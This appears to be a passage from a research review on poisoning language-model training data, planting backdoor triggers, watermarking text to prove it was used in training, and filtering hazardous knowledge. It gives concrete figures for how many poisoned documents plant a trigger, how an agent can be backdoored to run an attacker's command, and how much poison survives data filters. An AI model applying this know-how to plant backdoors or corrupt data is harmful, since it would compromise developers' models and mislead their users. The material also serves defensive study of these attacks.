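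The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random places. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much and twice as much text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

A poisoned document was ordinary text up to the trigger phrase and random gibberish after it. A model that learned the connection would write gibberish whenever it saw the phrase. The researchers gave each model 300 prompts, with and without the phrase, and compared the perplexity of its output. If the phrase raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably degraded.

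The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The effect wasn't diluted in the largest model, even though it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German after a trigger more than 80% of the time, whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

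However, the number of poisoned examples required depends on the setting. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes attempts to fine-tune models to answer a user called Michael in German. Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, did not learn this from 15,000 poisoned examples alone, but did from about 50,000. Qwen3-8B learned it from 500 poisoned examples mixed with 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400. So clean data can strengthen a planted behaviour. Too much clean data weakened the effect when there were only 500 poisoned examples, but 1,500 still worked among 400,000 clean ones.

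Nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough for today's largest models. Olmo 3's training mix is about 23 times the size of the largest training set that Souly and colleagues used.

Without the trigger, their models wrote normally. In a related experiment, they planted the switch to German in a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and its scores on eight standard tests were all within one percentage point of the clean model's. An attacker wants these results, but they are also evidence against the idea that a few hundred documents can make a model generally worse.

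### Why a trigger needs so little text

Suppose k poisoned documents show one continuation of a certain phrase and m clean documents show another. A model that simply matched its training data would give the poisoned continuation a probability of

$$\frac{k}{k+m}.$$

An attacker can choose a trigger that appears nowhere else, so m is zero and the fraction is 1, however large the rest of the corpus is. Suppose instead that someone uses 250 documents to teach a model that the capital of France is Lyon. If 100,000 clean documents give the capital as Paris, the fraction is 0.25%. The formula is too simple, since it implies that a single document could plant a trigger, when 100 failed. But it helps explain why clean text outweighs a false statement about a common subject and doesn't affect a trigger. Someone who wants to make a model worse at everything has to compete with the clean text on every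 subject.

Narrow subjects fall in between. If only 50 clean documents discuss an obscure village, 250 false ones would make up 83% of the training documents about it. In an experiment reported by AIhub (2025), researchers replaced 0.001% of a training set's tokens with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to repeat harmful medical claims.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured general damage directly. They pretrained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the training data was corrupted, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase roughly followed a power law:

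$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}}{P_{\text{clean}}}-1\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where ε is the poisoned share of the data. They used larger shares than backdoor studies do, because they were looking for overall damage.

The exponent *a* determines how much harm a small poisoned share can do. Halder and colleagues prove that if the training objective changes smoothly with that share, *a* should generally be 2, so halving the share cuts the damage to a quarter. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time.

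To explain this, they solved a much simpler problem, a regression in which extreme examples carry much of the information. A number q sets how rare the extremes are, and a larger q makes them rarer. If the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the damage is proportional to the poisoned share raised to the power q/(q+2). If examples far outnumber parameters, the power is 2 − 2/q. With q = 4, cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 1,000 reduces the damage by a factor of 100 in the first case and about 32,000 in the second. Nobody knows which case is closer to a real language model. In both cases the damage depends on the poisoned share, so a fixed number of documents does less harm as the corpus grows.

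### What later training removes

Developers train a model further before releasing it, and this can weaken whatever a poisoner planted. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, the German backdoor slowly faded. When they fine-tuned the model to answer German questions in English, it almost disappeared. But this fine-tuning targets the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor wouldn't know what to train against.

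Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor through the whole process. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to run a command of the attacker's choice. The table shows how often a finished agent did so at least once in 32 attempts at a prompt with the trigger:

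| Model size | Trigger that can occur in ordinary use | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting one success in 32 tries as a successful attack favours the attacker, but an agent in real use may meet the trigger many times. The poison was 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as much as the 250 documents in the earlier study. With 0.0005% poisoned, or 500,000 tokens, the largest model still ran the command occasionally. The poison again left its general abilities unharmed. After pretraining, the poisoned models of that size averaged 58.5% on standard tests and the clean one 58.3%.

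Later training was much more effective against a planted opinion. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, pretrained models on web text mixed with made-up comments that favoured one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When the comments were 0.1% of the tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After ordinary instruction training, this difference shrank from 19.0 points to 2.6. For the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, it shrank from 18.6 points to 7.4.

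The larger models mostly lost the opinion, whereas in the experiments by Hu and colleagues it was the larger models that kept the backdoor. One possible reason is that instruction training changes how a model answers everyday questions but never includes the backdoor's trigger. If so, this training would probably also repair some of a general loss of quality, since that loss affects everyday answers too.

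A backdoor is an odd choice for a data owner, because it harms whoever runs into the trigger and gives the trainer no reason to leave the owner's text alone. One use fits an owner's interests better. In its account of the 250-document study, Anthropic mentions that someone could put a trigger on a website so that models produce gibberish when they retrieve its pages. This would interfere with an assistant that reads the page for a user, which altered wording can't do. It would work only on models that had learned the trigger and kept it through later training, and a developer who discovered the phrase could delete it from the input.

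### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, is intended to do general damage to AI models. Its organizers ask website owners to hide links in their pages that lead crawlers to corrupted training data. On the project's website, they cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that machine intelligence threatens humanity and write, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems."

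Nobody has publicly confirmed who runs Poison Fountain. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, relays a report by the technology site *The Register*, whose unnamed source said the project's members work for major US AI companies. The source also said the data is computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The project promises a "practically endless" supply of it.

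Code is a sensible choice, since wrong code can look normal and companies care a lot about how well their models program. But public code is already full of bugs, so models have had to learn from imperfect examples. A trainer can also run code to test it, which is harder to do with an essay. And because the project gives its poison to any crawler that follows the links, a trainer can download many samples and use them to teach a filter to recognise others like them.

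Landymore reports no measured effect on any model, and at launch it was unclear how many sites would join or how easily companies could filter the data. The closest experiment is in *Train in Vain* (2026), which tested a way for owners of code datasets to change their code so that it still works but is worse for training. When 10% of a fine-tuning set was changed this way, models ended up clearly worse at writing code than the baseline. When only 1% was changed, the model StarCoderBase performed about as well as it had before fine-tuning. Other ways of altering the code had little effect unless all of it was altered, and some models trained on code altered in those ways did better than the model trained on clean code.

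These results don't transfer easily to Poison Fountain, because its code is broken and it targets pretraining. One per cent of a trillion-token corpus is 10 billion tokens, compared with perhaps a few hundred files for a fine-tuning set.

### Traps that waste a crawler's time

Crawlers also overload servers, which many website owners find a more immediate problem than training. *Creepy crawlies* (Ryabitsev, 2026) describes the load on the site that hosts the source code of Linux, the operating system most web servers run. At any moment, 14 of the site's processor cores are busy solely with producing pages for scrapers, more than all legitimate use takes up. Scrapers could download the project's whole history with one command, but they request a separate page for each of its 1.48 million changes. The site also hosts 922 near-identical copies of the project, so there are well over a billion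 pages to request, nearly all of them duplicates.

Ryabitsev's site is a maze by accident, but some owners build mazes deliberately, adding links that people won't see or follow and that lead a crawler through page after page of filler. In 2025 Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, began to offer its customers such a maze, called AI Labyrinth. A language model writes its pages, which contain scientific facts unrelated to the customer's site. Cloudflare used facts to avoid spreading misinformation. The maze wastes the crawler's time and helps Cloudflare recognise bots, since hardly any human visitor would click through several layers of it. A model trained on the pages would learn little about the customer's site, but it wouldn't learn falsehoods.

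Nepenthes, a free program from the same year, can do both jobs. It generates endless pages of links and sends them slowly to delay the crawler. The owner can also have it fill the pages with babble, random text that imitates the word patterns of real writing, hoping it ends up in a training set. Poison Fountain is meant only to corrupt the data, and delaying a crawler would reduce the amount of poison it collects.

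A trap that wastes a crawler's time works as soon as the crawler enters it, and the owner can see the result in the server's logs. Babble can damage a model only if it gets past the trainer's filters, and the owner will probably never find out whether it did. Some trainers now have a language model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues tested this step and found that it removed gibberish and other unnatural poison, but about two thirds of the false claims written in normal prose were left in.

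### What a thousand sites could supply

Suppose 1,000 websites each serve 1,000 poisoned pages of 1,000 tokens to a crawler, and the crawler saves them all. Together the pages contain a billion tokens, which would be 0.1% of a trillion-token corpus if they were all included.

Graf and colleagues provide a rough idea of what would get in. They inserted comments into pages from Common Crawl and ran the pages through the tools used for Olmo 3. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments. Of the pages with surviving comments, 5.5% passed the filters for spam, language and quality. Applied to the thousand sites, those rates give:

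| Stage | Poisoned pages | Tokens | Share of a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Served to the crawler | 1,000,000 | 1 billion | 0.1% |
| After text extraction | 719,000 | 719 million | 0.07% |
| After filtering | about 39,500 | about 40 million | 0.004% |

Pages with their original comments passed the filters only slightly more often, at 7.2%, so most of the loss comes from filtering that removes ordinary web pages too, rather than from detection of the poison. A page of pure poison might pass less often than these estimates suggest, because it has no good text around it. Deduplication might also remove near-identical pages from one generator, although it made no difference in the experiment with comments.

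About 39,500 documents is roughly 160 times the number that planted a trigger in the 2025 study, so a thousand cooperating sites could in principle supply enough text for a backdoor. But their 0.004% share of the corpus is very little for general damage. Supplying 1% would take about 250,000 such sites, or about 1.5 million for a corpus the size of Olmo 3's.

A site that generates pages automatically could serve far more than 1,000. But a small gardening blog with ten million pages of computer code would be easy to spot, and a trainer can limit how much text it takes from each site.

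### Acting together

Some people see poisoning as a form of protest. Stuff (2026), a South African technology site, describes it as part of a tradition of workplace sabotage that includes hotel workers putting salt in the sugar bowls. A Reddit group about poisoning, founded in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

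How many people such a movement needs depends on whether they all write the same thing. Members who each post different nonsense add only a little noise to an enormous corpus, but if they all repeat one claim about a subject that few others discuss, they may supply most of what a model learns about it. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, comments making up only 0.001% of the tokens raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the favoured company by 11.2 points, though instruction training cut the effect to 2.3 points. That share of a trillion tokens is 10 million, or about 220 from each of the 46,000 followers. To get that much past filters at the rates above, each follower would have to write about 5,500 tokens, roughly the length of a long magazine article.

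Contributors to a specialised dataset need far less text to have an effect. If a company fine-tunes a coding model on 10,000 files from one forum, the forum's members could reach the 1% level in *Train in Vain* by altering 100 files. According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, the models that hospitals and banks use often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks, so poison could do more harm there than in the big chatbots the movement wants to corrupt.

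The movement's most visible successes probably didn't involve training. AdNews reports that coordinated groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes creating a web page of false claims about tech journalists' talent for eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated the claims within 24 hours. Companies don't pretrain and release a new model in a day, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through web search. A search company can undo this kind of damage by removing the page from its results, without retraining a model.

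Protesters would also struggle to use poisoning to win concessions from AI companies. A strike puts pressure on an employer because everyone knows who is striking and what would end it. Protesters would have to disclose their poisoning to bargain with it, which would tell the company what to filter out.

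## Can a hidden mark prove that a model was trained on a text?

An owner who wants an AI company to pay for a text, or to stop using it, needs evidence that the company trained on it. Companies rarely publish their training data, so the evidence usually has to come from the model. A data watermark, hidden in the text before publication, can provide this evidence without making the model worse.

### Why membership inference is weak evidence

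Membership inference treats an unmarked text as training data if the model predicts it unusually well. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that this can never be convincing proof, because nobody can work out the false positive rate. That rate is how often the test would give a positive result for a model that had not trained on the text. Measuring it would require training the same model many times without the text, which an owner can't do because the rest of the training data is secret and even one training run is too expensive.

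Owners can instead compare the text with others that the model cannot have seen. A newspaper might compare an article from 2022 with articles published after the model's developer stopped collecting data. But the newer articles mention events and people that are not in the training data, so the model would predict the 2022 article better even if it had never trained on it. Comparing articles from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this problem, but it can't show whether the model trained on older articles. The developer may also have last crawled the newspaper long before the cutoff, in which case the model may not have trained on the articles published just before it.

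Even unpublished drafts are an imperfect comparison, because a finished article usually differs from its drafts in quality, and publishing it changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could just as easily have picked Leo Osborne. A model trained on none of the books would still predict "Harry Potter" better than "Leo Osborne", because the web is full of reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. The same problem affects a real lawsuit in which authors pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, since a model can learn a plot from an encyclopedia article.

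A company could also challenge the test in court. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that these tests often flag examples that only resemble the training data. The company could show the court several such examples to cast doubt on the accusation.

Zhang and colleagues do accept one kind of evidence from unmarked text. If a short prompt makes a model recite a long and distinctive passage, the model almost certainly trained on that passage or a copy of it. The New York Times used such recitations as evidence in its lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Most owners can't get this kind of evidence, because models seldom recite text that appeared only a few times in their training data.

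### Choosing the mark at random

A data watermark gives the owner a fair comparison because the owner sets it up before publication. The owner lists many possible marks, picks one at random, publishes it and keeps the others secret. Later, the owner measures the suspect model's loss on every mark and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the model has never trained on the published mark, that mark is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The p-value, the chance of ranking at least this high by luck, is therefore

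$$p=\frac{r}{K},$$

where r is the published mark's position and K is the number of possible marks.

Suppose a newspaper generates 1,000 random strings and hides one of them, chosen at random, in its articles. If the model gives that string the lowest loss of the 1,000, the p-value is 0.001. If the string has the third-lowest loss, the p-value is 0.003. The model may well give some strings a lower loss without having trained on them, perhaps because they look like product codes. The test is still valid, because the newspaper had only a one in 1,000 chance of picking the string that would have had the lowest loss anyway.

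A p-value of 0.001 means that a result at least this strong would occur 0.1% of the time if the model had not been trained on the text. It does not mean there is a 99.9% probability that the company trained on it. An owner who used this threshold to test 50 models that had not been trained on the text would have about a 5% chance of getting at least one false positive.

The calculation also requires that the choice of mark doesn't influence what other people write. Zhang and colleagues suggest a random nine-digit identifier for each news article, or a random string hidden in the page's code. Hardly anyone would discuss either, whereas people might discuss a memorable name.

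### Early marks needed many copies

Mapmakers used to draw fake streets to catch competitors who copied their maps. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov et al., 2024) adapted the idea to training data. Unlike a copied map, which shows the fake street, a model can train on a trap and retain no measurable trace of it.

The researchers inserted traps, passages written by another language model, into thousands of public-domain books. The books then went into the pretraining data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens. On books without traps, two standard membership tests had AUCs of only 0.51 and 0.52, barely better than chance. These are the AUCs for the traps, using the most successful of three tests:

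| Length of trap | 10 copies in the book | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

A thousand copies of a 100-token trap total 100,000 tokens, about the length of the average book in the experiment. No novelist would print that much trap text, but a news site could spread hidden copies over its articles. Even then, an AUC of 0.748 would leave considerable doubt about whether a model was trained on a single book. Meeus and colleagues also did not use a ranking test that limits false positives.

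In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) used random marks and compared them with unused ones. One kind was a random string at the end of each marked document. In small models, marking more documents made the string easier to detect, though marking more than about 200 helped little. The signal was weaker with more training text and stronger in larger models.

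To test a large model, Wei and colleagues used strings that were already in its training data. Programmers on the StackExchange websites often post hashes, which are long, random-looking codes computed from files. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, had trained on these pages. Its developers had made most of the training data public, so the researchers could count how often each hash occurred. Detection was reliable for hashes that occurred at least 90 times. One 128-character hash produced a very strong signal after only 12 occurrences, while shorter ones needed more than 100. Many copies within a single document helped much less than copies spread over several documents.

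This is unusually good evidence because it comes from the pretraining of a large model. But Olmo 3's training mix is about 16 times as large as BLOOM's, and nobody has shown that 90 copies would be enough at that size.

Wei and colleagues also replaced letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "а" for the Latin "a". The random choice of which letters to replace served as the mark. Readers see nearly the same text, but the marks interfere with each other when many owners use this method. Detecting either kind of mark requires the probabilities the model gives to each token, which many commercial services don't reveal.

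### Publishing one version and keeping the others

Repetition is less important if the owner can combine weak signals from many documents. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, have a language model rewrite each document several times, using a different secret key each time to nudge its choice of words. The owner publishes one version and keeps the rest private. For document i, the owner then calculates

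$$d_i=\text{PPL}(\text{public}_i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\text{PPL}(\text{private}_{ij}),\qquad t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt n}.$$

PPL is the suspect model's perplexity, m is the number of private versions, n is the number of documents, and s_d is the standard deviation of the differences. Suppose an owner has 400 documents, the public versions have a perplexity 0.3 lower on average, and s_d is 2. Then t is −3 and the p-value is about 0.001, although the difference would be far too small to detect in any one document.

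Private rewrites are a better comparison than an author's drafts because the same process produced all the versions. They also avoid the bias of comparing a person's original with a machine's rewrite, since language models tend to assign higher probability to machine-written text than to human writing.

Rastogi and colleagues continued pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on 6.7 billion tokens, including rewritten questions from four public tests. Each question appeared once, and each test made up less than 0.001% of the tokens. Their method gave p-values between 0.000007 and 0.0007, while ordinary membership inference did no better than chance. When they ran the method on text the model had not seen, the lowest of 12 p-values was 0.07.

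Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, later tested the method with many random sets of keys on models that had never trained on the marked data. They found that it could produce false positives more often than its p-values implied. One possible explanation is that a key sometimes favours words to which a model already gives higher probability. The public versions would then all look slightly more predictable for the same reason, but the formula treats the documents as independent.

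The method also replaces the owner's wording with a machine's. That may be fine for exam questions, but a poem reworded by a machine would no longer be the poet's own.

### Tests that need only the model's answers

An outsider can often see only the text that a commercial model writes. Three recent methods work under this condition.

#### Invented facts

In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) invented an Argentine dessert called Heritage Pie, which contains pheasant, okra and papaya. They had a language model write many different documents about it. An owner who publishes such documents can later ask a chatbot which country Heritage Pie comes from or which meat it contains, and check whether it answers Argentina or pheasant rather than alternatives such as France or turkey.

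In models with 160 million parameters, trained from scratch on 100 million tokens, 256 documents were enough for a statistically significant signal. Cui and colleagues then continued pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model on another 100 million tokens and 1,000 documents about the pie. After further training on trivia questions, the model gave the right details 76.5% of the time, almost 16 standard deviations above what randomly chosen details would have scored. But the pie documents made up over 0.5% of the text in that stage, far more than one owner could normally supply to pretraining.

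A reader who comes across Heritage Pie on a cookery site might think it is real, so Cui and colleagues propose hiding the documents from people. They argue that any damage to data quality then affects only unauthorised scrapers. This underestimates the harm, because the false facts, like other hidden text, can still reach search engines and people who use screen readers. A chatbot that has learned about the pie will also repeat the false facts to its users, who have not wronged the owner.

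If one of those users writes a blog post about the pie, another model can learn the false fact from the blog. The mark would then be false evidence against a company that never used the owner's pages. Dull, obscure inventions carry less of this risk than interesting ones.

#### Invisible cues and replies

*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, first published in October 2025, for marking a document without changing its visible words. The mark is a sequence of 32 invisible characters, in which the first 20 are the cue and the last 12 are the reply. The owner repeats them in different parts of the document. To test a model, the owner gives it a passage containing the cue and checks whether the model's continuation contains the reply.

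Li and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on sets of 1,000 blog posts, poems or news articles, of which 40 or 60 carried the mark. The test detected 29 of 30 marks. In more than 100,000 attempts, the models never produced the reply for an unused mark. They report this as a false positive rate of zero, but ranking one mark against 99 unused ones guarantees only that the rate is at most 1%. An owner would need 999 unused marks to guarantee a rate of at most 0.1%.

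The method still worked when 50 owners each marked their own documents. Under the same conditions, the older lookalike letters gave no significant signal. This comparison put the lookalikes at a disadvantage, since each owner had only 40 to 60 documents, compared with 256 in a similar experiment by Wei and colleagues.

These results come from fine-tuning that updates a small set of added parameters and goes through the data three times. Li and colleagues do not claim that the marks would survive pretraining. The test also fails if a chatbot's interface removes the reply before the owner sees it. When Li and colleagues asked public chatbots to repeat 130 invisible characters, DeepSeek returned all of them and ChatGPT returned 32.

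#### Pairs of words

Huang and colleagues hide the mark in the choice of words. The owner picks 250 pairs of words at random, such as "below" and "prevent", and has a language model edit the texts so that the two words in each pair appear together more often. The owner later asks the suspect model to write thousands of short texts and checks whether the words in these pairs appear together more often than the words in pairs that were not picked.

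The p-value depends on how many of the owner's pairs appear together unusually often in the model's output. Suppose 10% of all possible pairs do. By chance, about 25 of the owner's 250 pairs would too. If 40 do, the p-value is about 0.002. The calculation is valid for any model, because its only randomness is the owner's choice of pairs.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 edited test questions and collected 20,000 outputs from each. They detected the mark in 58 of 60 runs at a significance level of 5%, compared with 36 for the best earlier method that needs only text. When other documents diluted the marked text to 3.3% of the training tokens, the median result was still significant for all four models. At 0.7%, it was significant only for the two larger models. Huang and colleagues leave pretraining for future work.

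The edits change much of a question's wording and sometimes its answer. The overlap in three-word sequences between the original and edited questions was only 0.28 to 0.41, depending on the test. A language model judged that the edits changed the answer to 4% of the questions in one test. *LexiMark (2025)* makes smaller changes, replacing the least predictable words in a sentence with even less predictable synonyms. This makes membership inference more successful, but an owner would still need to choose the edits at random and have unused alternatives to compare them with to get a trustworthy p-value.

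### What removes a mark

Deduplication is a problem for any mark that depends on repetition. Cui and colleagues tested a filter that deletes long passages when they occur in several documents. It removed about half of the identical 100-token marks but missed random 10-character strings, which were too short, and the pie documents, which all used different wording. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) similarly makes each copy of a copyright trap slightly different, so that deduplication is less likely to remove the copies by accident. A trainer who looks specifically for the traps could still find them.

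Ordinary data cleaning removes few invisible characters. Li and colleagues reconstructed six public cleaning procedures, and five left all 130 tested characters in place. The sixth removed seven, which was not enough to break the marks. Some procedures gave marked text a lower quality score, so a trainer might discard it, in which case there would be no training on it to detect.

They also tried generic attacks on the marks. The table shows the percentage of marks that remained detectable in the text after each one:

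| Change to the text | Invisible cues and replies | Lookalike letters |
|---|---|---|
| Lowercasing | 100% | 0% |
| Spelling mistakes | 100% | 0% |
| Synonyms for half of the words | 99.9% | 90.7% |
| Swapping neighbouring words | 99.7% | 1.2% |
| Repeating or deleting words | 58.4% | 0% |
| Paraphrasing with a language model | 0% | 0% |
| Translating into another language and back | 0% | 0% |

Li and colleagues point out that paraphrasing a whole training set is expensive. But a trainer can simply delete invisible characters, as with ExpShield's.

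Current chatbots can also recognise such marks. Hellmeier (2025), in *Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods Against Large Language Models*, hid the words "Secret Message" in a dummy text using ten methods based on invisible characters, unusual spaces or lookalike letters. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised all ten marked texts and correctly classified the original as unmarked. The experiment included only one unmarked text, so it is weak evidence about how often the models would flag unmarked text by mistake. None of the six models tested could recover the full message when told which method Hellmeier had used. When given the method's source code, GPT-5 and Gemini each recovered it about half the time.

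Hellmeier concludes that owners don't need to worry that someone will quickly read the hidden message. That matters if the message is confidential, but a trainer who wants to remove a mark only has to notice it, not read it. The experiment tested whether models can spot marks in a prompt, not whether they retain them after training.

Word pairs and invented facts are harder to find and delete because they don't depend on unusual characters. The word pairs remained detectable in most tests after random deletions, synonyms or added emoji, but Huang and colleagues don't expect them to survive unrestricted rewriting. An invented fact should survive a faithful paraphrase, which would keep the claim that the pie comes from Argentina. Most of the fluent false claims survived the rewriting test by Graf and colleagues.

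### Watermarks in AI output

AI companies can also watermark the text their models write, so that they can recognise it later. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, treats this as a separate task from marking a dataset. But a watermark in a model's output can become a data watermark if someone trains another model on that output.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that marks part of the vocabulary as "green" before the model writes each token, then makes the model slightly more likely to pick a green one. Anyone who knows the rule can count the green tokens. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a person would use about 9 green tokens and the marked passage has 28. The chance of that happening by accident is about 7 in 100 trillion. Rastogi and colleagues use this method to make their public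 and private versions differ.

A model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint preference for the tokens that the watermark favors in each context. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on questions and answers written by another model. Their test gave a p-value below 0.00001 even when only 5% of that text was watermarked. They fed watermarked text into the model and examined its next-token predictions, which requires more access than seeing its written answers. Huang and colleagues tried a version of the test that uses only written answers, and it succeeded in 10 of 60 runs, compared with about three expected by chance.

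A model can learn to write watermarked text itself. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), researchers deliberately trained models to do this and found that further fine-tuning on normal text could remove the ability. So if a company finds no watermark in a rival's output, the rival may still have trained on text from the company's model. Finding a watermark doesn't show that the rival copied the text directly either, because people post chatbot answers all over the web.

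### What a detected mark establishes

A properly tested mark shows that the model's behaviour depends on the owner's secret random choice. The simplest explanation is that the marked text, or a copy of it, was in the training data. The mark doesn't show where the trainer got the text. If a newspaper licensed its articles to an aggregator that legally sold them to an AI company, the test result would be the same as if the company had scraped the newspaper's site. The newspaper could put one mark on its website and another in the licensed copies, but if someone reposted the website version, the newspaper still couldn't tell which of those two copies the company had used.

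The mark also doesn't show that the owner refused consent or that the training was unlawful. Wei and colleagues note that training on an owner's data does not automatically infringe copyright. Nor is the mark evidence of harm, because a model can memorise a hidden string that appears in every article and still be unable to reproduce any of the articles. A negative result doesn't clear the company, because many marks in these experiments were too weak to detect.

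An owner could also cheat by testing many strings and claiming to have chosen the most successful one in advance. Li and colleagues want a trusted organisation to hand out the possible marks and record a cryptographic commitment to the chosen one before publication. The commitment is a code that keeps the choice secret but lets anyone check it later. This wouldn't stop someone else from copying a published mark into unrelated text, which could make an innocent company look guilty.

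The lawsuits discussed by Zhang and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues rely on recited passages or summaries, not on data watermarks. Researchers have mostly tested the marks on models they trained themselves. Rastogi and colleagues present paper abstracts and blog articles as real-world cases, but they had added these texts to the training data. Researchers also tested BLOOM, which others had trained, but the strings had got into its training data by accident, and they could look up whether the data contained a given string.

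Li and colleagues, whose team includes a legal scholar, think a positive test could make judges more likely to presume that a company used the text, though its weight would depend on how the rules of evidence develop. They also suggest that a company that fine-tunes models for customers could cooperate by letting an auditor check for marked documents. In a lawsuit, the company's own records would be much better evidence than any statistical test, so a mark may be most useful for persuading a court to order the company to produce those records.

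## Could unlearnable text keep dangerous capabilities out of models?

A newspaper can still demand payment after it finds out that a company trained on its articles, but finding out after training is too late if the model has learned to help someone build a weapon or break into computers. Dual-use research, which includes some work in biology and security, is valuable to science but could also help people cause harm. If researchers published this work as unlearnable text, their colleagues could still read it, models trained on it would learn nothing from it, and no AI company would have to cooperate.

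Nobody appears to have proposed this in print. Zhao and colleagues, whose TextCloak cut one model's score on medical exam questions from 64% to 41%, present their method as a tool for privacy and ownership and don't mention hazardous research. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues come closest in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), where they suggest hiding watermarks and decoys in sensitive datasets. A watermark helps officials trace a leak, and a decoy is a fake record that raises an alarm when someone opens it. Neither stops a model from learning the rest of the data.

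The proposal is therefore an inference from work done for other purposes. It assumes that a model lacks an ability if it hasn't trained on the relevant text, that few other copies of the information exist, that the protection holds against a trainer determined to break it, and that models don't lose useful knowledge along with the dangerous kind.

### Does missing text mean a missing ability?

Developers can test the first assumption by deleting text before training. A model can't learn from a deleted document, so these experiments show roughly the most that making text unlearnable could achieve.

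In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They listed key terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology and filtered out every training document that contained at least two of them. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents, many of them probably harmless. In the last stage of training, a variant of the filter passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which cleared almost half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

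O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with a public multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge that stands in for the dangerous kind. A model can score 46% on this test by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, their models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance. These models showed no measurable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

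Anyone can download an open model and fine-tune it on the missing material. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, typically fail within a few hundred steps of this training. The filtered models substantially resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. That is a big improvement, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the safeguard would cost less than $100 for someone who already has suitable texts. O'Brien and colleagues expect the texts to be the main obstacle, because the test and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to produce.

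Filtering also fails when the prompt contains the information. O'Brien and colleagues asked filtered models 1,000 questions, each with a scientific abstract containing the answer, and the models did well. Further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous topics prevented this. But none of their safeguards, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

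Later work suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They tried removing individual medical tokens and removing whole documents. With token removal, an unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the largest filtered model. With document removal, it needed about 1/30. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams.

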